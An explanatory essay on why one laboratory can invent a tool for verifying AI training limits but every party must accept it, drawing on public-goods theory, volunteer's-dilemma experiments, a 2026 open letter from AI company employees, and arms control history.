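# Developing coordination technology alone and adopting it together

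## Inventing a coordination tool and agreeing to rely on it

Coordination technology is any tool that helps parties with conflicting interests reach, check or keep an agreement. Examples include seismometers that detect underground nuclear explosions and, more recently, devices that show what the chips in a data center are doing. One laboratory may be able to invent such a tool by itself, but every party to the agreement has to accept it before it can do any good.

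Two rival states might consider promising not to train any new AI model above a certain size for one year. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Both states would continue inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. The same chips can often do both jobs, so counting chips would not show whether a state was keeping its promise. A laboratory in one of the states might then build a device that reliably distinguishes training from inference, even when the data center's owner tries to fool it. The device would record how much power the machines draw and copy a sample of the traffic between them. A separate computer would then repeat a small part of the work and compare the results with what the owner declared.

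Nothing has yet changed between the two states. The rival still has to let a foreign device into buildings where its companies keep their most valuable secrets. The state that paid for the device has to open its own buildings too, because the promise applies to both. Each government also has to decide whether a clean reading is enough for it to keep its own chips off training for another month, and how it will respond to a bad one. If either government refuses any of this, the device will not be used.

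### The tools and the parties

The device in this example is a verification tool, a method or device that gives one party evidence of whether another is keeping agreed rules. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. When a promise binds both states, each is the prover in its own data centers and the verifier in its rival's. The verifier would like to see everything, but the prover would like to reveal only that it is keeping the rule, because the same machines hold its trained models and its customers' data.

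For this reason engineers try to build tools around narrow claims. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples: that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm with its own pilot system, on a single rack of Nvidia chips, so it has a stake in the field's success. It acknowledges that some tools serve only one claim, and that it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims come first. So even while building a tool, a developer is guessing what the future parties to an agreement will want to check.

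In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) describes four sorts of verification tool for AI:

- Meters on a data center's existing equipment record a few quantities, such as power draw, from which a verifier can infer the type of work without any sensitive data leaving the site.
- Secure mechanisms inside the chips themselves support limited claims about how the owner is using them.
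- Spot checks rerun a small portion of the declared work to see whether it matches.
- An AI inspector, which is a trusted AI system, examines the prover's secrets, gives the shortest sufficient answer (that no breach occurred, for instance) and then wipes its memory.

The imaginary device above combines metering with spot checks.

A mediation tool takes in information or proposals from several parties and returns a result they can all rely on. A simple one would accept a seller's lowest price and a buyer's highest price in confidence and announce only whether a deal is possible. A state can sometimes use a verification tool without the other side's help, for example by photographing a rival's building sites from orbit. But a mediation tool is useless if only one party trusts it, because the other won't give it honest information. IFP's AI inspector is meant for verification, but it resembles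 a mediation tool because the prover has to trust it with secrets and the verifier has to trust its answer.

Mutual adoption means that every required party has accepted a tool, installed it where needed, and acts on its results. Each of these requires separate consent, so a government may agree to one and refuse another.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can be excluded. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as international examples. They contrast these with club goods, such as academic journals, which many people can use at once but an owner can close to outsiders. A working design for a verification tool may be either, because other states can copy it without using it up, but its inventor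 can keep it secret.

The standard theory assumed that the available amount of a public good is the sum of what each member of a community provides. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a sea wall limits how much water the wall can hold back. Hirshleifer expected this rule to apply where each person is responsible for one link of a chain and so has a veto over the total. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the amount. This tends to happen when one prize is overwhelmingly important to the community and anyone's effort has a chance of winning it. The search for a vaccine comes close to this case.

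Suppose three parties make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The table gives the amount of the good under each rule, and what happens if one party alone does more.

| Rule | Formula | Efforts 2, 5, 9 | Largest effort rises to 12 | Smallest effort rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 12 | 9 |

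Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who supplies the extra three units. Under the best-shot rule, extra effort counts only if it comes from the leader or from someone who overtakes the leader. Under the weakest-link rule, the leader's extra effort is wasted.

Intermediate cases exist as well. In a short correction to the original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight, so that X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it gives the weakest link. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ applied to the same three efforts yield 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, a good for which the laggard matters most but the leaders still add something. (Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives the best shot.)

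The correction also contains a result about two contributors to a weakest-link good. Each has a maximum it would contribute, however much the other gave, and the two match each other up to the lower maximum. If one would contribute up to 3 and the other up to 6, both contribute 3, and the keener party cannot raise the level of the good by contributing more to its own link.

Which of these rules applies also affects how much people hold back. Hirshleifer found that the usual shortfall in public goods is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because somebody who skimps on the lowest stretch of a sea wall floods along with the neighbors. The shortfall is larger under the best-shot rule, since a laboratory can save its money if it expects another to find the vaccine. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public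 Goods*, tested these predictions on human subjects and reported strong confirmation. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

Rival states are in a harder position than neighbors behind a sea wall, because one of them may prefer to have no agreement at all. The weakest-link model assumes that everybody wants more of the good and that they differ only in how much they will contribute. A unanimity rule better describes the position of a government that wants no agreement, however rich or technically able it is. Under unanimity, each required party answers yes or no, and one refusal blocks the result. If the party whose effort was 2 in the example refuses, the outcome is zero, whereas the weakest-link rule would have left the group with 2 units. The outcome is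 also zero if the party whose effort was 9 refuses. A state may spend more than anyone on verification research and still keep foreign devices out of its data centers.

If each party can contribute only 0 for no or 1 for yes, the minimum contribution is 1 only when everybody agrees, so unanimity is the limiting case of the weakest-link rule. In practice, the two problems need different remedies. If a party is willing but poor or slow, the others can raise the minimum by giving it money, training or spare equipment, but none of that helps with a party that objects to the agreement itself.

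### What one actor can do alone

Inventing a coordination tool looks at first like a best-shot good, where the single best effort determines what everyone gets, while adopting it looks like a unanimous vote. The comparison between invention and a best-shot good is debatable, and such goods tempt each actor to let someone else pay for the research. But the comparison is close enough to raise the question of how much one actor alone can shorten the time to mutual adoption. If one actor finishes a working device two years early, mutual adoption may come two years earlier, a few months earlier, or no earlier at all, depending on what the other parties were waiting for.

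An actor that wants to try can do three main things. It can fund research, so that a working tool arrives sooner. It can publish its methods, so that a rival's engineers can look for hidden flaws and build their own copy. And it can demonstrate the tool on real equipment, letting outsiders watch and perhaps try to defeat it. Funding mainly speeds up the invention. Publication and demonstration may also affect whether the rival agrees to rely on the tool, since evidence can sway a government that refuses because it suspects a trick, but not one that doesn't want a deal.

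### The letter of July 2026

The question is practical because people who build the most capable AI systems have asked for tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need a way to buy time. Yet every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

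In a single sentence, the signatories then ask the US government to back international work on such tools, so that the world could choose how fast automated AI development moves. By 29 July, 1,171 employees had signed the letter, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a count of 1,324 a few days later. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the day of publication has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

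Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and may not make the world any safer. It could promise to slow down if its rivals do the same, but such a promise is of little use if the company cannot see whether they have. A verification tool could let it check.

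The letter's signatories ask for tools to be developed but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, do not call for a stop or a pause. They leave open who would have to accept the tools afterward and on what terms. In a personal comment printed under the letter, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In another, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Both can be right, since a company can design a mechanism without giving up its competitive position.

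IFP's report, written in response to the letter, is more guarded. IFP objects that the signatories don't specifically justify their claims and that their request could cover many different policies, but it largely agrees that tools are needed. It argues that within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits today without new technology. Between countries, governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut data centers down, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. IFP considers none of its four kinds of tool mature, and by what it calls an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would mean starting to work on acceptance before the tools are ready.

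*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a plan that starts with a step one company can take alone and extends to coordination beyond any company's power. Anthropic commits on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries would need the whole industry, and some help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Coordination with authoritarian governments comes last, although Amodei does not insist on the order. He proposes only an attempt at it, "to the extent this is possible", and the one difficulty he names is verifying compliance.

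## Whether development is a best-shot good

Calling the invention of a coordination tool a best-shot good means claiming that one working design is enough for everyone, that one party's use does not use it up, and that parties that did not invent it can still obtain it.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the model in this way to fundamental advances in AI safety, in areas such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified). On this view, resources should go to a few key technical problems, provided that the solutions can then reach the whole world. Each of the three claims is only partly true of verification tools.

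### Testing the premises

Shared use causes the least trouble, at least for the design itself, which costs almost nothing to copy. An installed device may cost a great deal, and installing it takes skilled people. Blomquist and colleagues list specialized talent, computing power and research money among the resources that run short when several parties want them. If only a handful of engineers can install a device in a working data center and confirm that nobody has altered it, two states that want it in the same month will compete for their time.

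Whether one design is enough depends on what it has to do. Each verification tool checks a narrow claim, so a meter that shows chips are only running inference is little help with an agreement about how a company trains its models. One design can therefore be the best shot for at most one claim. A tool may also have several parts that all have to work. If the owner of a data center can feed false traffic to the device imagined earlier, the result may be unreliable even if the power readings are accurate. Something like the weakest-link rule applies to the parts of such a tool, even if the finished tool is a best-shot good for the states that want it.

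Research also accumulates. The head of Amodo, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), points out that the work combines knowledge of data center hardware, machine learning and cybersecurity. A team that finally produces a working design will probably have borrowed from others, for instance by using a way of cheating that another group discovered and published. To that extent the efforts add up, and Hirshleifer's weighted formula can express the mixture by counting every team's effort but giving the largest the most weight. For the earlier efforts of 2, 5 and 9, illustrative weights of 1 for the largest, ½ for the middle one and ¼ for the smallest give a total of 9 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 12. Three more units from the leader would raise the total by 3, while three more from the laggard would raise it by 0.75.

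A duplicate project may be worth funding because projects can fail. If two independent teams each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. The second team's work is redundant only if the first team succeeds, and funders don't know whether it will when they commit the money.

A more serious difficulty is knowing when somebody has succeeded. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, but a verification tool has to work against a well-funded state that studies it and looks for a way around it. The inventor's own tests can't settle this, since the inventor will mostly test for tricks it has already thought of. tomsmilton argues that early development can happen in public but that red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker, requires the offensive and defensive skills of a national cyber agency. He suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute, a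 government body that tests AI models, try to disguise one kind of workload as another in his company's pilot. Until someone capable has made such an attempt, the inventor has only a prototype, which may not be the good the parties need. The "single successful effort" therefore usually involves at least two organizations, one that builds the tool and one that attacks it.

The premise of access fails most plainly, because an unpublished design in a company's files does nothing for anybody else. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that governments might keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead over other countries. A second reason for secrecy is that safety work and capability work overlap. Better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, for example, can improve oversight and also help somebody build a more powerful system. Blomquist and colleagues regard monitoring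 tools and testing protocols as easier to separate from capabilities, which is good for verification, although a detailed account of how to catch cheating may also teach people how to cheat.

Secrecy, however, can make this technology less useful to its inventor. A state can use a vaccine to protect its own population without telling anyone, but it gets little from a device for checking a mutual promise until its rival accepts the device too. The rival is unlikely to accept something it can't examine, so the inventor has a selfish reason to share the technology, unless it can use it for one-sided surveillance or wants to sell it. A firm that expects to supply data centers worldwide has a reason to pay for the research, but it also has a reason to withhold the details.

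Development is close to a best-shot good when the parties have settled on a narrow claim, much of the groundwork is public, outsiders have attacked the design, and the inventor lets others have the invention. Under those conditions one actor can supply it for everyone, though it doesn't follow that anyone will.

### Why nobody may build it

Suppose, for illustration, that two states would each gain 10 if both adopted a certain tool, and that building it costs 6. Let p be the probability that both will adopt the tool once it exists. Assume that an unadopted tool is worthless, a second tool adds nothing, p does not depend on who builds the tool, and each state cares only about its average result.

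A state that builds alone spends 6 for an expected gain of 10p, so its net return, 10p − 6, is positive only if p exceeds 0.6. The two states together expect to gain 20p from the same spending, so the project is worthwhile for them jointly whenever p exceeds 0.3. If p is between 0.3 and 0.6, neither state will build alone, although both would benefit from building together.

When p = 0.5, a lone builder pays 6 for an expected gain of 5 and so loses 1, while the other state gains 5 without paying. If they split the cost, each pays 3 and has a net gain of 2. A vague understanding that they will share the cost is not enough. If the other state pays, staying out yields 5 and joining in yields 2. If it doesn't, staying out yields 0 and building alone yields −1. Staying out is better in both cases, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma, this time over the research budget. They can escape it with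 a binding arrangement under which neither state's money is spent unless both pay.

Now let p be 0.8, so that each state's expected gain from a finished tool is 8. Either state would build the tool if it were sure the other would not. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, who have enough reason to provide a public good whatever others do. The problem remains because there are two such actors, and each would prefer that the other build the tool. The table gives one state's expected return.

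| This state's choice | The other state builds | The other state does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Do not build | 8 | 0 |

This is a volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) analyzed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of the diffusion of responsibility. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither state has a choice that is best whatever the other does. The game has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone) where exactly one state builds. In each, the builder gets 2 and the other state gets 8. If the states choose at the same time and nothing marks out either as the builder, they have no way to settle on one of these equilibria.

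There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both states build with the same probability, q. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Building yields 2 for certain.
2. Not building yields 8 if the other state builds and 0 if it doesn't, so on average it yields 8q.
3. A state will leave its choice to chance only if the two options are equally good. Otherwise it would simply take the better one. So 8q = 2, and q = 0.25.
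4. Each state fails to build with probability 0.75, so neither builds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, or about 56%.

Exactly one state builds 37.5% of the time, and in the remaining 6% or so both build and one wastes its 6 units. Each state gets an average return of 2, or 4 in total, whereas a single designated builder would have produced a total of 10. Diekmann likewise found that the mixed equilibrium gives very low payoffs.

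Each state could get that same 2 by building for certain. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, recall that under game theorist John Harsanyi's solution concept, players in this situation should therefore volunteer. If both states reasoned that way, both would always build the tool. So the 56% figure is a prediction from one standard way of solving the game, and the theory alone doesn't establish that rivals would behave as predicted.

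Doubt about adoption reduces the chance that a tool enters use in two ways. For any p above 0.6, the same steps give q = 1 − 6/(10p), so a lower p makes each state less likely to build. A lower p also makes a finished tool less likely to enter use.

| Chance of adoption, p | Each state builds | Nobody builds | Tool is built and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 36% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 44% | 50% |
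| 0.8 | 25% | 56% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 73% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When p falls from 1 to 0.8, the chance of ending up with a tool in use falls from 64% to 35%. If the tool were already finished, that chance would fall by only a fifth. The incentives to develop and to adopt are linked, even if the two steps are separate, because the builder pays for a tool whose value depends on its rival's later decision.

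### What people do in experiments

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once for money. Every member of a group received €10 if at least one of them volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In groups of three, 31% of subjects volunteered at the lower cost, close to the equilibrium rate. At the higher cost 20% did, compared with an equilibrium rate of about 11%. At least one person volunteered in 67% of groups at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one.

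The comparison is relevant to doubt about adoption because the formula depends on the ratio of the cost to the expected benefit. Raising the cost from 50% to 80% of the benefit changes that ratio as much as keeping the cost at €5 and cutting the chance of receiving the €10 from 100% to 62.5%. However, Kopányi-Peuker's subjects faced no such uncertainty, and people may not treat a doubtful benefit as a smaller one. In groups of 15 or more, the cost made no significant difference and every group had at least one volunteer, though there were only 16 such groups. Among the earlier experiments that Kopányi-Peuker reviews, one by Healy and Pate found that higher costs reduced volunteering in groups of two and six, while one by Hillenbrand and Winter found no systematic effect.

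The equilibrium also implies that each member of a larger group is less likely to volunteer, by enough that the group is more likely to have no volunteer at all. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals did volunteer less in larger groups, but that groups without any volunteer became rarer. Their groups had 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 members and played 20 rounds, and volunteering cost a quarter of what each member gained from having a volunteer.

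They explained the result with a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes err. *Application*, a chapter that refits this model to their data, estimates that each person volunteers with a probability of 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of 12. These rates imply that about 7% of the groups of 12 would have no volunteer, compared with 22% in the standard equilibrium. For pairs, the figures are 11% in the fitted model and 6% in the standard equilibrium. Errors move the volunteering rate toward one half, lowering it where the theoretical rate is above one half and raising it where the rate is below. The theoretical rate in the example of the two states was 25%, so people in their place would probably build somewhat more often than the formula implies.

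It also matters when someone volunteers. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any member could make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two thirds of those the investment came at the last moment. Otsubo and Rapoport, by contrast, found that members of groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts. Waiting until the last moment does little harm when everyone knows the deadline and the investment takes effect at once, but research on a verification tool may take years, and nobody knows how much time there is.

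The order of moves can decide which state builds. If one of the two states could publicly commit to not building, the other would build, because it would get 2 by building and 0 otherwise. The state that refused would get 8. A government can rarely make such a commitment credible, since it can always start a program next year and its rival knows that. Order also mattered in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, which supported the theory strongly when subjects moved in sequence and less strongly when they submitted sealed bids at the same time.

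These experiments leave out much of what makes verification research hard. A volunteer in the laboratory always produces the whole benefit, whereas a research team may spend its money and produce half a tool or none. The participants were also students playing for €10 rather than defense ministries. But the experiments are evidence against the view that nobody will volunteer to produce a shared benefit. tomsmilton says that AI verification suffers from a first-mover problem and from the bystander effect, the tendency of individuals to help less when more onlookers are present. The experiments support the claim that individuals help less in larger groups better than they support the idea that large groups fail to act. Some volunteers, including tomsmilton's own company, have already begun work on AI verification, so the open question is whether their efforts are large enough to produce a working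 tool.

### What an outside funder changes

Building is more attractive when someone else shares the cost, though how much more depends on the form of the help. Weesie and Franzen analyzed a version of the game in which the volunteers split the cost equally. In the example with p = 0.8, a state that builds then gets 5 if the other also builds and 2 if it doesn't, an average of 2 + 3q. Setting this equal to 8q gives q = 0.4, and the chance that nobody builds falls from 56% to 36%. They tested the idea with a questionnaire mailed to students in Berne, with 465 observations, a benefit of 100 points, costs of 40 or 80, and groups of two, four or eight. The exact predictions fitted badly, but people were more willing to volunteer when costs were shared, as the theory predicts.

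If an outside funder pays 3 of the 6 units for any state that builds, a lone builder breaks even at p = 0.3 instead of 0.6. This eliminates the range of p in which the project is worthwhile but no state would build it alone. At p = 0.8, each state now builds with probability 0.625, and the chance that no state builds is only 14%.

Offering the same money to just one of the states works less well, because it does not determine which state builds. The unsubsidized state would still rather build the tool than go without it, so either state building alone remains an equilibrium. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, found that players with unequal costs do not necessarily settle on the equilibrium in which the lower-cost player volunteers, even when it is also the less risky one. A funder that wants to be sure of a tool can avoid this uncertainty by paying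 the full cost and commissioning a particular laboratory.

The funder doesn't have to be one of the rivals. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in a rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", although the states with the most advanced systems are currently competing with each other. tomsmilton proposes the UK for a similar role because it doesn't train frontier models and has expertise in both AI and security. He wants the AI Security Institute to start a verification team and run early grant rounds for companies, nonprofits and academics, perhaps together with philanthropic funders. He acknowledges that he is "talking our own book", as his company works in the field.

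Such a funder takes over the builder's financial risk, but adoption remains uncertain. If the funder pays the full 6 units and benefits only if the tool is adopted, funding is worthwhile only if it values adoption at more than 6/p. That threshold is 7.5 at p = 0.8 and 60 at p = 0.1. Several possible funders can also end up waiting for one another, as the two states did.

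## What mutual adoption requires

In the examples of the two states, the chance of adoption was a single number, p. In practice it depends on several decisions that different people make, sometimes years apart.

### Five events that go by the name of adoption

A government accepts a method when its experts agree that the tool would work well enough for a given agreement. Its representatives sign the agreement, and the government ratifies it by completing the steps its own law requires before the agreement is binding. For an American treaty, those steps include approval by two thirds of the Senate. Installation means putting the equipment in place and switching it on. The government acts on results when it lets the readings guide its conduct.

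These events need not come in that order, and one doesn't guarantee the next. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors (Vaynman, 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*), but the treaty is not in force because several states have not ratified it. A state can also later stop cooperating. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls it the last binding transparency framework for those weapons.

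Governments may also fail to act on what they find. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing an agreement long after the opponent has stopped (NIPP 2026). If so, a more sensitive detector would change little, since the government would have known about the violation without it.

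Vaynman gives a different reason for hesitation. A state that publishes its evidence may reveal how it was collected, and the opponent can then close off that source. If the state keeps the evidence secret, others have to take its accusation on trust. Commercial satellite images ease the problem because a government can show them to allies and its own public.

### Tools sorted by the consent they need

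Some tools work without the other side's permission. Others need access to its territory or equipment. A third group works only if the parties let the tool's answer settle a question without seeing the evidence behind it.

| Consent needed | Examples from arms control | Counterparts for AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellites, distant seismometers, spies | Images of data center sites; human, cyber and signals intelligence |
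| Access | On-site inspections, sensors at a factory gate | Power meters, taps on network traffic, interviews with staff |
| Acceptance of a verdict | An outside inspectorate that reports only whether a state complied | An AI inspector, a mediation tool |

The groups overlap, since an AI inspector, for instance, also needs access. Whistleblowing is hard to classify too, because an employee can talk to a foreign government without permission, but a program to protect such employees from their own state needs that state's agreement.

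*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months: security features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. The paper notes that national intelligence may be feasible unilaterally, but rates it as more adversarial than the other layers, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness.

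Governments can work on that layer before there is a treaty. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies build and deploy their own means of monitoring AI computing power, and that they improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. How much this would help support an agreement depends on what the parties want to check. Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that nobody is hiding a data center. Satellite photographs may help find a large building with a large power supply, but they are much less useful for telling whether the chips inside are training a model or running one, which was the question in the imaginary agreement between the two states. A government might learn the answer from a spy or a cyber intrusion, but it would be hard to show to anyone else.

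### Satellites before and after 1972

A tool can be useful before everyone has consented to it, as satellite reconnaissance was for its first decade. The United States recovered its first spy satellite photographs in 1960 without asking Moscow for permission. Diplomats had already explored how photographic and radar satellites might help verify arms control, in talks that followed a Geneva conference in late 1958, according to the declassified history of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

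Formal acceptance came much later, on 26 May 1972, when the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, known together as SALT I, after two and a half years of negotiation. The State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions intensive research into ways of verifying possible agreements without entering the other side's territory. *1972 SALT I* (1972) reproduces Article V of the Interim Agreement, under which each side checks compliance by "national technical means," monitoring with its own instruments from outside the other's territory, and promises not to interfere with the other's means. Both agreements also prohibit deliberate concealment that impedes verification.

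So each government could start using its satellites before obtaining protection for them. The promises still mattered, because even a tool that needs no permission works less well when a rival hides things from it. Vaynman recounts that in 1979 US officials worried that the Soviet Union had acquired secret details of American satellites and could use those details to hide violations of the next agreement, SALT II. Members of Congress questioned whether national technical means would still be sufficient.

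Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare SALT I with a failed 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers. The 1964 plan depended on inspections, which Moscow rejected and which American officials privately doubted they could accept themselves. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellite surveillance then improved enough to make a deal without inspections possible. Because satellites could count silos and submarines more reliably than the missiles themselves, the negotiators limited launchers.

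The original claim is therefore too broad. Every party has to consent to a mutual agreement, but a party has to consent to a particular tool only if the tool requires that party to grant access or to trust it. When both states could cheat, one side's satellites are not enough, because each state must be able to monitor the other well enough to detect cheating. A state that perfects its own instruments may still face a rival with poor ones.

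### When one party will accept a tool

For tools that do need consent, a simple condition separates acceptance from refusal. Let V be the value to one party of its rival's restraint, and r the chance that the rival really does hold back when the tool is in use. Let C be the cost of the party's own restraint and E the cost of the secrets that the tool exposes. The party accepts if

V × r − C − E > 0.

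Having no agreement, so that neither side holds back, is valued at zero. Suppose, for illustration, that V is 10, r is 0.9 and C is 6. The rival's restraint is then worth 9 on average to the party, which leaves 3 after subtracting the 6 it loses by restraining itself. It accepts if the harm from exposure is less than 3.

| Party | Chance of rival's restraint | Exposure cost | Net value | Decision |
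|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | Accepts |
| Second | 0.9 | 4 | −1 | Refuses |
| Second, with perfect detection | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | No gain from accepting |
| Second, with exposure halved | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | Accepts |

Even if detection is perfect, which is assumed here to make the rival's restraint certain, the second party is only indifferent between adopting the tool and refusing it. Halving how much the tool reveals, with no improvement in detection, is enough to win its consent. A laboratory that spent its whole budget on accuracy would therefore improve the tool but not secure the agreement.

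Reducing exposure does not always make adoption worthwhile. A third party might expect to lose only 1 from exposure but see a 0.6 chance that its rival will show restraint, for a net value of −1. Halving its exposure raises that only to −0.5, while raising the chance of restraint to 0.9 brings it to 2. Research should therefore address what the reluctant party fears, whether that is a device that can be fooled (a problem of authentication) or one that reveals too much (a problem of certification). Finding out which may be difficult, since a government that fears exposure has reason not to explain exactly what it is hiding.

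The table also leaves out the link between accuracy and exposure. Inspectors often catch more cheating by looking in more places. If the extra inspections that raise the chance from 0.9 to 1 also add 1 to each party's loss from exposure, the first party still gains 1 and the second still loses 1.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this conflict to explain why states spend so much on weapons ($2.7 trillion in 2016) when an agreement to limit arms could leave both sides better off. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections. They argue that a state often refuses because inspectors would learn more than whether it is cheating.

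In their model, state A monitors state B, which may try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes visible at once. If the attempt fails, A's monitoring detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two states the cost of arming and conflict, a surplus S that A can use to reward B for complying. Let G be what B would gain from new arms compared with being caught and punished. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, B will not cheat if

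[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, so the left side is what B can expect to lose and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, again only for illustration, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so monitoring must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If B would gain 80 from the new weapons, the minimum rises to two thirds. Coe and Vaynman call the need for this minimum the transparency requirement.

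Their security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. As inspections become more intrusive, A learns more about B's defenses, until it would rather use that knowledge in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once τ exceeds one half. In the first case, any level of monitoring between a third and a half will support a deal. In the second case, no level will, because a deal requires more monitoring of B than B can safely allow. The simple acceptance condition includes this mechanism only implicitly, in E. B's exposure is dangerous because it gives A a reason to break the deal, and A can't credibly promise to ignore what it has learned.

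If monitoring revealed no militarily useful information, a deal would always be possible in this model, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and respond as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave A no worse off.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the parties limit. Small activities that a state can carry out quickly, at many sites, or under civilian cover require closer inspection. The severity also depends on what else is near the limited activity. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which would take inspectors to a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could take them to many military bases.

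### Iraq, the interwar navies and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. The office that concealed those programs also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and a search of his palaces would have shown how he protected himself. He had reason to fear this, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States went to war.

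The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them, and the naval treaties had no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on either would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard," because France would doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack if it saw how weak British forces were. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

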